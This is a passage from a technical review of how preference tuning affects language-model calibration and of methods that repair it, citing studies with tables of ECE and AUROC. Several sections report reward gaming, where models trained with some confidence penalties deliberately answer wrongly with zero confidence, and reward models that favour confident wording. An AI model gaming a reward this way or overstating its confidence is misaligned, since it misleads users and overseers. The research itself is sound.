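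Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, and longer training worsened it further. Alpaca, a dataset that GPT-3 expanded from 175 human-written tasks to 52,000 examples, did the most damage. Conversations written by volunteers did less, perhaps because they were more varied. Three epochs of PPO on the Alpaca-tuned model did not significantly change its calibration.

This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 plots, which only compare the model before and after the whole process and would look the same if instruction tuning had caused all the damage. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to calibration. Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA had already prevented most of the damage from instruction tuning, so it may have prevented damage from PPO too. And two of their three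 tests measure how well the model continues existing text, which a reward for good responses might hardly affect.

The theory that cross-entropy training promotes calibration applies only when the training data represent the task. Thousands of similar synthetic instructions don't represent trivia or exam questions, so the harm from instruction tuning doesn't contradict the theory.

Which stage matters most also seems to depend on the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many ways a story could plausibly continue after each stage of tuning the OLMo-2 models. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning reduced this number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by only 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. These figures measure the variety of the text, not its calibration, but they make it less surprising that studies of different models find different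 stages responsible.

### A larger comparison on factual questions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared base and tuned versions of five models on about 22,000 factual questions. Their confidence measure is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They report that tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many errors with a confidence of at least 0.95. This overstates the change in reliability, because the tuned models gave such high confidence to two to four times as many answers. The last column of the table shows the share of those answers that were wrong, calculated from their counts:

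| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong at confidence ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

A confidence of 0.95 implies an error rate of no more than 5%. The base models got fewer than 5% of these answers wrong, while the tuned models got far more than 5% wrong. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points, but that explains less than half of the rise in ECE in every row.

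Part of the increase in confident errors after tuning comes from the chat format. Huang, Li and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, without the markers of a conversation. Confident errors dropped from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The base models made 63, 92 and 18. The researchers conclude that the changed weights account for most of the increase, but by these counts only about half of it remained with plain prompts for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for LLaMA-3-8B. These shares are rough because the counts differ from those in the main comparison, but the format clearly matters a lot.

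Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This matters for self-grading because it usually takes place within a conversation. A grader might therefore be less overconfident if its own claims were presented as someone else's.

To test DPO's contribution to overconfidence, Huang, Li and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to cap how far training could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses. On Mistral-7B, this reduced confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary DPO. This supports the theoretical argument that DPO's loss encourages overconfidence by always rewarding a wider gap.

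### When every sample agrees

Tuning can damage sampling consistency too badly for a temperature adjustment to repair. Huang, Li and colleagues found that disagreement among sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones. When they drew ten new answers to the questions that tuned models had confidently got wrong, 68.4% of the errors persisted, with the same false name or fact recurring.

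In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often ten sampled answers to a TruthfulQA question all had essentially the same content. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. Agreement between samples can't rank the answers to these questions, because they all get a confidence of 1. Token probabilities still carried a little information about which answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.603 in Liu's main experiment.

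The effect varies widely across models. Tuned versions of LLaMA-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B gave uniform answers to only 5.5% and 1.0% of the questions. In a series of models based on Mistral-7B, the share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Tulu-3, which went through DPO and then reinforcement learning, reached only 0.5%. The training recipe therefore matters more than whether it includes a preference stage. The share also depends on the method of comparing answers. In the main experiment, Liu found uniform answers to 40% of questions when comparing word pairs and 79% when comparing numerical representations of meaning.

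### Reward models prefer confident wording

A tuned model may also write "Confidence: 9" after a wrong answer, which sharpened probabilities don't directly explain. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, trace this overconfidence to the reward model. They first asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The scores were fairly spread out before preference tuning but clustered near the top after PPO or DPO.

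"Taming Overconfidence in LLMs: Reward Calibration in RLHF" looked for the cause of this overconfidence in reward models, using RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The reward models were told that responses should include a confidence score, then shown two copies of the same response, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. A good reward model should favor the high score on the better response and the low score on the worse one, but these models consistently favored the high score on both. They also chose the worse response much more often when it had a high score and the better one had a low score than when neither had a score. A model trained by DPO, which implicitly defines a reward, had the same bias.

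Leng and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M retrains the reward model on both responses, each with high and low confidence. For every prompt, the loss is

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The reward model learns to favor confidence in better responses and doubt in worse ones.

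PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence s, measured from 0 to 1, before the reward model scores the response. It then compares that score r with a running average m of recent scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if its stated confidence is 0.9, but only 1.2 if its confidence is 0.2. A response that scores 0.5 gets a higher reward at the lower confidence, 0.8 rather than 0.1.

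The table shows Llama3-8B's results when it answered without reasoning first. The third row is a control, in which Leng and colleagues added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts but kept the biased reward model.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: ECE / AUROC | SciQ: ECE / AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 / 0.589 | 0.093 / 0.607 | 0.461 / 0.551 |
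| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 / 0.582 | 0.068 / 0.651 | 0.425 / 0.544 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.222 / 0.511 | 0.096 / 0.505 | 0.548 / 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 / 0.557 | 0.027 / 0.612 | 0.399 / 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 / 0.584 | 0.032 / 0.589 | 0.349 / 0.486 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B, ECE fell in 9 of their 12 combinations of test and prompting style. For Mistral-7B, ECE mostly rose, but by tiny amounts. ECE could fall even as a model became more confident because PPO also improved accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and that average rose only from about 0.93 to 0.94.

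The control is better evidence for the mechanism. Ordinary PPO prompts don't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias has few chances to affect one. When some prompts did ask for one, PPO raised Llama3-8B's ECE in 9 of 12 cases. In three cases, the bias removed all information from the stated confidence. The AUROC was 0.5 and the ECE exactly equaled the share of wrong answers, as they would be for a model that always states full confidence.

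PPO-M and PPO-C lowered the ECE on all three tests in the table, but the AUROC never exceeded 0.612. The methods made the model less overconfident but not much better at distinguishing its errors from its correct answers. They also don't directly reward accurate probabilities. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so a response with an above-average expected score gets the highest expected reward at a stated confidence of 1, even if that expectation is uncertain. The score also measures whether a response is preferred, which isn't the same as whether it is true.

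Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to DPO, and this version improved ranking more clearly. For Mistral-7B on school math problems with step-by-step reasoning, the AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 and the ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Ordinary DPO on the same data raised the AUROC to 0.595 and lowered the ECE to 0.346, so some of the benefit came from the additional preference data.

### Three training methods on the same data

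Studies of separately released models can't isolate the training method, because the data differ as well. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. They took confidence from the probability of the chosen label on four of the tasks, and from a normalized P(True) on math and trivia. The results are averages over the seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
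|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues summarize their results by saying that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Both were clearly worse than supervised fine-tuning, but only DPO's AUROC got worse relative to the starting model. GRPO's AUROC hardly changed, and ECE improved under all three methods.

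Even the fall in DPO's AUROC comes from a single task, the school math problems in GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Averaged over the other six tasks, it was 0.812 before training and 0.811 after. The math result is based on few errors, since the model got about 94% of the problems right.

The paper attributes the lower ECE under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy. Better accuracy explains much of the average change, but not the result on trivia without supporting documents, where GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.2 points while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191.

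On the trivia questions, the model's confidence before training jumped from near 0 to near 1 at a point where only about a third of its answers were right. After GRPO, the jump came at roughly 50%, a more appropriate point to switch from "No" to "Yes", though the model still gave almost no intermediate values.

The reward encourages this sharpening. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and GRPO gave 1 point for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time. A model that always says "Yes" to them averages 0.70 points, while one that says "Yes" with probability 0.7 averages 0.58. The best policy is therefore to put all the probability on the more likely verdict. Cross-entropy loss on the same labels would instead be lowest when the probability of "Yes" is 0.7. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of only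 0.001, was too weak to prevent the sharpening.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found the same contrast. Models trained with GRPO gained more accuracy than those trained with supervised fine-tuning but stayed overconfident, while the fine-tuned models were much better calibrated, even on unfamiliar data. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces. If nearly all the sampled responses assign a very high probability to the final answer, there are too few well-calibrated ones to reinforce.

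These experiments compare training objectives well, but they don't show what ordinary preference tuning does to a base model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's last stage of training was GRPO, so supervised fine-tuning may have helped partly by repairing earlier damage. All three methods also used external labels of correctness. That is very different from instruction tuning on Alpaca, and explains why supervised fine-tuning helped calibration here but harmed it in the work of Zhu and colleagues.

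The DPO pairs were also unusual in that, for math and trivia answers, the rejected response was an empty string. A model can satisfy that preference by writing anything, so those pairs don't train it to distinguish a true answer from a plausible false one.

### From answers to claims

All these comparisons concern short answers or single predictions. Testing the effect on individual claims would require having a model write long texts before and after ordinary preference tuning, then comparing its confidence in each claim with whether the claim is true. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. Most work on confidence in long texts starts with a tuned model and tries to improve its calibration.

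The nearest substitute is the test by Zhu and colleagues on entities in Wikipedia text, because it measures confidence in facts within running prose. Instruction tuning worsened calibration there too, and PPO had little further effect. But the sentences came from Wikipedia, so the test doesn't measure confidence in facts in text the model generates.

How much of the calibration loss on short answers carries over to long ones probably depends on the confidence signal. Token probabilities are the most likely to lose calibration in the same way, because the model samples long answers from the same sharpened distribution as short ones.

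The short-answer results seem to understate how well sampling consistency works. On biographies, tuned Llama3-8B had an AUROC of 0.831, far above the 0.51 that Huang, Li and colleagues found for tuned models on short questions, although differences between the people described may account for part of the gap. Long answers leave more room for variation, but length alone doesn't guarantee it. Liu found that even with answers of 200 tokens, the tuned model gave uniform answers to a third of TruthfulQA questions, compared with none for the base model.

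Long answers pose a further problem for stated confidence because a reward model gives the whole response one score. It can't separately reward confidence in the true claims and doubt about the false ones, so a general bias toward confident wording would raise stated confidence in both. Liu and Wang describe a similar difficulty with GRPO, where the sampled answers contain different claims, so their rewards differ mainly because of content rather than calibration.

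Preference tuning need not damage calibration. Liu and Wang avoid the problem by building preference pairs that contain the same claims at different confidence levels. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to state a confidence for each sentence of a long text. In its experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct remained severely overconfident after supervised fine-tuning, but DPO on pairs with labeled confidence largely corrected this. This reverses the order that Xie and colleagues found, and suggests that the criterion for preferring a response matters more than the choice between DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

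A before-and-after study would also have to separate changes in confidence from changes in content. If tuning makes a model state fewer obscure facts, its claims become easier to grade, and its ECE can fall even if its grading hasn't improved. Having the model grade the same fixed set of claims before and after tuning, as well as its own claims, would separate the two effects.

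## Repairing calibration with external labels

Further training can undo much of the overconfidence that preference tuning causes, but it requires questions with known answers. Xie and colleagues did this with supervised fine-tuning on a model whose last stage of training had been GRPO. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried a similar repair on four models that had gone through RLHF or DPO, using 3,000 multiple-choice questions from general, medical and science tests.

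Calibration-aware fine-tuning comes in two versions. In the basic version, the model trains only on the letter of the right answer, with the usual cross-entropy loss. The other version also trains on the text of the question and adds a penalty for miscalibration. To compute the penalty, a program sorts the questions into bins by the model's confidence and measures the accuracy in each bin. The penalty then pulls the model's confidence in each bin toward that accuracy.

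The table gives the ECE and accuracy on 2,000 new questions from the same tests. Temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Basic version | Version with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 62.3% | 0.113 | 0.024 / 64.1% | 0.090 / 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 43.4% | 0.060 | 0.038 / 44.8% | 0.047 / 60.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 / 62.1% | 0.067 | 0.054 / 66.1% | 0.099 / 85.1% |
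| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 63.3% | 0.080 | 0.065 / 65.1% | 0.098 / 83.0% |

The basic version lowered every model's ECE and slightly raised its accuracy. It also seems to have kept most of the gains from preference tuning. GPT-4 chose the repaired model's response over the original's in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

Temperature scaling alone achieved half to nine tenths of the same reduction in ECE. It did better than the basic version for all four models on a measure that covers the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. The study reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the models better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

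### When repair costs accuracy

Xiao, Hou and colleagues also offer a theory of when a model can regain its calibration without losing accuracy. Their threshold is the highest accuracy that a given type of network can reach with an ECE of 0. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", meaning that it can in principle reach an ECE of 0 without becoming less accurate. A model above it would have to lose accuracy to do so.

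The results are consistent with this. The basic version improved both accuracy and ECE, while the second version raised accuracy much further but usually ended with a higher ECE. Without the penalty, the second version reached 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated. Training on the penalty alone brought the ECE close to 0 but lowered accuracy to 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

Nobody can yet calculate the threshold for a real network, so the theory can't be used to predict which models are repairable. It also applies only to the probabilities the network itself produces. Replacing every confidence afterwards with the model's overall accuracy gives an ECE of 0 at any accuracy, but the confidences then no longer rank the answers. The large accuracy gains were mostly limited to the tests used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a different set of science questions, the two versions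 of Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B were both about 80% accurate.

### Why a Brier term rewards honest confidence

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues have the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward. With "correct" equal to 1 or 0,

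reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Suppose a model's answers to a certain kind of question are right 70% of the time. Its average reward depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The average is highest at the true rate of 0.7. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

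p² − (q − p)²

The second part is 0 only when q equals p, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating or by hedging. The first part grows with p, so the model also gains by finding better answers.

Both terms of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model that had a 70% chance of being right and said so would average −0.21, while a model that deliberately answered wrongly and stated a confidence of 0 would get 0. Adding the correctness term raises the honest model's average to 0.49 and leaves the other model's score at 0.

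Some penalties for miscalibration fail when combined with a reward for correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, the total reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Like the Brier penalty, this penalty is lowest on average when q equals p, the model's chance of being right. But at p = 0.5, stating that confidence gives an average reward of −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. Damani and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy task in which the model had to predict the next "arm" and could also name one that didn't exist. With the logarithmic penalty, it soon named the nonexistent arm nearly every time, with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were 0, which is perfect, but its accuracy was also 0. With the Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Its Brier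 score of 0.22 was about what it would have got by stating 0.344 every time, so it was well calibrated, but its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Which rewards pay for mistakes

The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the difference by noting that the Brier score can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit. But a bounded penalty can also fail if it is large compared with the reward for being right, so this explanation is incomplete. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive general conditions for a safe reward. Higher confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. Reporting the honest confidence must give the highest average reward, and this average must not fall as the chance of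 being right rises.

They then trained small models with safe and unsafe rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on DeepMath, a set of math problems, and on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about several source texts, with two of the texts removed. The stated confidence is c.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | HotpotQA, easy / hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
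| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% / 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% / 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% / 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 20.2% / 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier term is doubled, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward than an honest attempt if the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%. The model therefore gave up most often on hard questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On BigMath, an easier math dataset, doubling the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. Cutting the weight of the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth also prevented the problem.

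The ordinary Brier term penalizes a confidence that is 0.2 too high as much as one that is 0.2 too low, but other safe rewards penalize one error more than the other. Tan and colleagues found that most of their models leaned toward over- or underconfidence as the theory predicted. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident.

A reward that is safe in theory can still give poor results in training. One that combines features of the Brier and logarithmic scores met all the conditions, but the model trained with it reached 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. All these experiments used single answers that are either right or wrong, and models with at most about 4 billion parameters.

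### A reward for every sentence

For long texts, *LoVeC* trains a model to add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, a judging model reads search results and rates how accurate each sentence is on the same scale. Dividing by 10 gives a confidence c and an accuracy f. The GRPO reward is, apart from a scaling factor, the average over all sentences of

1 + [f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)] / R

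where R is a constant. The reward for a sentence is highest when c equals f, and it drops very steeply for confident errors. When the score of a false sentence rises from 9 to 10, the squared error only rises from 0.81 to 1, while the logarithmic penalty jumps from 2.3 to a cap of 13.8. This steepness seems to help. On WildHallu, the collection of things people had asked chatbots about, the ECE was 0.025 with the logarithmic reward, 0.087 with squared error and 0.108 with absolute error. The choice made less difference to how well the scores ranked the sentences.

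This reward doesn't meet the conditions of Tan and colleagues because its accuracy bonus is small. Under the published code, a sentence that is certainly false earns about 31.6 points with a confidence of 0, while a sentence with an even chance of being true earns about 27.7 on average with a confidence of 0.5. A model could gain by writing obvious falsehoods and marking them as false. This didn't happen in the experiments, where average accuracy was 0.73 after GRPO and 0.72 for the original model, and the length of the text hardly changed. But training lasted only one epoch, and a KL penalty kept the model close to the original, so longer training might give a different result.

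*LoVeC* also has a DPO version. GPT-4o rates each sentence of a response using the same kind of evidence. The preferred response uses these ratings as its confidence scores, and the rejected one contains the same sentences with randomly chosen wrong scores.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when every method scored the same fixed texts. Because the accuracy ratings are graded, the study uses a version of ECE for graded labels and replaces AUROC with a rank correlation. PopQA here refers to descriptions of people, cities, films and companies.

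| Confidence | WildHallu: ECE / correlation | Biographies: ECE / correlation | PopQA: ECE / correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.060 / 0.091 | 0.241 / 0.012 | 0.237 / 0.049 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.215 / 0.568 | 0.295 / 0.638 | 0.232 / 0.625 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152 / 0.511 | 0.258 / 0.560 | 0.259 / 0.527 |
| GRPO | 0.025 / 0.570 | 0.042 / 0.647 | 0.062 / 0.628 |
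| DPO | 0.050 / 0.604 | 0.073 / 0.656 | 0.017 / 0.631 |

The model trained only on WildHallu, so its good calibration on the other two sets is encouraging. The original model's stated confidence carried almost no information, and supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in ranking. GRPO and DPO then corrected the confidence scores but ranked sentences only slightly better than sampling consistency did. Their practical advantage is speed, because the model states its scores while writing and needs no further samples. In a test with Gemma-2-9B, this was about 20 times faster than sampling.

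Trained confidence and sampling consistency seem to catch different errors. Averaging the DPO scores with sampling consistency raised the correlation on biographies to 0.725, but the average had an ECE of 0.180.

The results carried over less well to short trivia questions, where the DPO version of *LoVeC* had an AUROC of 0.712. Another method reached 0.859 by training the same base model on 174,000 examples from the trivia set. *LoVeC* used about 5,600 examples, so the difference comes from some mix of more labels and more relevant ones.

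### Separating truth from confidence

Liu and Wang use a method called CURE to train a model's confidence in individual claims. The model reasons about a question and then lists candidate claims, each with a confidence. The final answer uses only the claims whose confidence passes a threshold.

In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learns this format from about 3,000 responses that VeriScore has checked against search results. A larger model has revised the confidence levels in these responses to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. GRPO then rewards the model for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.

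In the second stage, the model writes four responses to each prompt, and the one with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected response. The larger model corrects that response's confidence levels without changing its claims, and the corrected version becomes the preferred response. DPO on these pairs therefore trains the model's confidence, not its choice of claims.

The third stage uses GRPO to make the model's claims more accurate. A true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. This stage doesn't train the model on the words and numbers that express confidence, to avoid directly disturbing what the model learned in the second stage.

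Liu and Wang compared this sequence with simpler alternatives on FactBench:

| Training after the first stage | True claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| GRPO on truth and calibration together | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| GRPO on calibration only | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO on calibration | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
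| DPO on calibration, then GRPO on truth | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Rewarding truth and calibration together pushed about 95% of the confidence levels above 0.9. The reward included a Brier term, which in theory favors confidence that matches the probability that a claim is true, but its effect was too weak. Suppose 84% of the claims are true and the model gives them all a confidence of 0.95. Lowering every confidence to 0.84 would raise the average reward by only 0.012 per claim, while turning a single false claim into a true one at the same confidence would raise the reward for that claim by 1.9. GRPO compares whole responses that contain different claims, so differences in truth affect the comparison much more than differences in calibration. The same kind of term worked much better in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, where each question had a single answer.

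DPO on pairs that differ only in confidence raised the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648, and the last stage raised it to 0.667. The DPO stage didn't make the confidence levels more reliable as probabilities, since the ECE barely changed and the Brier score got worse. This may be because the pairs push each confidence toward 0 or 1 depending on whether the claim was true, and DPO doesn't necessarily converge to the actual frequency of true claims. Even after the last stage, the Brier score of 0.195 was worse than the 0.132 that a constant confidence of 0.844 would have achieved. CURE therefore improved the ranking of claims, but a user would still have to recalibrate its confidence levels to read them as probabilities.

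CURE did worse on biographies. The share of true claims rose from 45.7% with the original model to 65.9%, but the ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189, and the AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang explain that the original model was wrong so often that its uniformly low confidence happened to match its accuracy. This could account for the ECE, but not for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

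The comparison is further complicated because the original model's confidence comes from token probabilities, while CURE's is stated in the text. CURE's stated confidence was very poor at the end of the first stage, with an ECE of 0.438 and an AUROC of 0.618. The later training improved it, but not enough to overtake the original model's token probabilities, which were available without that training.

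Results were more favorable for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Its AUROC on biographies rose from 0.513 to 0.672, but its token probabilities had been nearly useless beforehand.

### Marking the steps of reasoning

Confidence can also guide what a model writes. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, introduces Calibration-Aware Generation, in which a reasoning model marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and bases its answer on the reliable ones.

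VeriScore, which is separate from the model, checks the claims in each step, and the share of supported claims determines the step's mark. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's answer, removing or softening whatever depended on unreliable steps. In a check of 1,000 examples, rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to reproduce the marks and the rewritten answers for about 5,000 prompts. Smaller models then practice with guidance from a larger model trained the same way.

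The main score combines the share of an answer's claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. Averaged over five sets of prompts, it rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward reached 68.0 for Llama and 69.2 for Qwen.

An ablation shows how much of this came from the marks. On biographies, the original Qwen3-14B scored 43.5. Training it on the rewritten answers without marks raised the score to 48.1, and adding the marks raised it to 54.7. The marks also directly influenced the answers, which got longer when the researchers changed marks from unreliable to reliable and shorter when they did the reverse. In the vision-language tests of Yang and colleagues, the confidence scores were much less closely tied to the surrounding text.

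Part of the improvement comes from shorter answers, which shrank by 56–63% for the three Qwen models. A mark with only two levels also can't distinguish a step that is 60% likely to be right from one that is 95% likely. The study reports that the marks separated accurate steps from inaccurate ones better than an untrained model's judgments did, but this measures discrimination rather than calibration.

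### Learning claim confidence from final answers

Labeling every claim is expensive, and Wu and colleagues tried to avoid it in their work on math, published in December 2025. They started from a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which the penalty for a wrong answer rises with the certainty the question requires. Stating the required certainty in the prompt didn't work. It hardly affected the model's refusals, and the model refused too often even when there was no penalty for mistakes.

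They therefore let the model state a confidence p and averaged the reward over all levels of required certainty. If every level is equally likely, the result is

reward = 2p × correct − p²

This equals correct − (p − correct)², the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. On the hard math problems of BeyondAIME, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with this reward had an AUROC of 0.902 for whole answers, compared with 0.786 for one trained only on correctness. Its calibration error was 0.177 rather than 0.560, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

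To get a confidence for each claim, the model splits its solution into steps and rates each one. Only the final answer has a label, so the program combines the ratings into one number to compare with that label. Multiplying the ratings can hide general overconfidence, because ten steps rated 0.8 give a product of about 0.11, which is a suitable confidence for a wrong solution. Taking the minimum works better, because it is 0.11 only if at least one step is rated that low. This rewards the model for finding the weakest step.

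GPT-5 again judged the individual steps, and the last column again gives the Brier score of a constant confidence:

| Model | True claims | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.8% | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-4B, product | 49.7% | 0.311 | 0.741 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-4B, minimum | 53.7% | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
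| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.130 | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

The small trained model ranked its own claims better than Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own, although the two sets of claims differed. Gemini's lower calibration error mostly reflects its higher accuracy, and neither model had a better Brier score than the constant prediction. Labels for final answers alone were thus enough to teach the small model to rank steps usefully, but not to give accurate probabilities. The method also depends on wrong steps usually leading to wrong answers, as they do in math. In a biography, a false date of birth doesn't make the next claim false, and there is no final answer to label.

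The model's ability to rank its answers carried over to factual questions better than its level of confidence did. On SimpleQA, training on math alone raised the AUROC for whole answers from 0.561 to 0.704 and lowered the calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459. But the model got only about 6% of these questions right, so an error of 0.459 means that its average confidence was still around 0.5.

### Where the correction comes from

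All of these repairs compare the model's confidence with something outside the model:

| Method | What gets a confidence | Outside check used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Multiple-choice answers | Answer keys for 3,000 questions |
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Single answers | Answer keys |
| *LoVeC* | Sentences | Web pages, for about 5,600 topics |
| CURE | Claims | Search results, for up to 4,000 prompts per stage |
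| Calibration-Aware Generation | Reasoning steps | Search results, for about 5,000 prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | Steps of a solution | Final answers to about 17,000 math problems |

VL-Calibration and SAVOR also need answer keys or annotations for most of their training. PPO-M and PPO-C need no answer key but rely on preference data from outside the model being trained.

The judge can be a copy of the model itself rather than a stronger model. *LoVeC* describes its GRPO version as free of an outside judge because a frozen copy of the model does the checking. When Llama-3-8B also replaced GPT-4o as the judge for the DPO version, the ECE on WildHallu rose from 0.050 to 0.098, and the rank correlation fell from 0.604 to 0.580. However, the copy reads retrieved web pages before it judges, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can correct its confidence from memory.

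Without labels, the correction has to come from the model itself. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) presents SECL, which works this way. SECL uses a model's judgments of answers to correct its confidence in them, on the assumption that the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. The model keeps training while in use, but only on the 6–26% of questions that an entropy-based test selects. Across four small models from three families and four subject areas, SECL lowered ECE by 56–78% without reducing accuracy.

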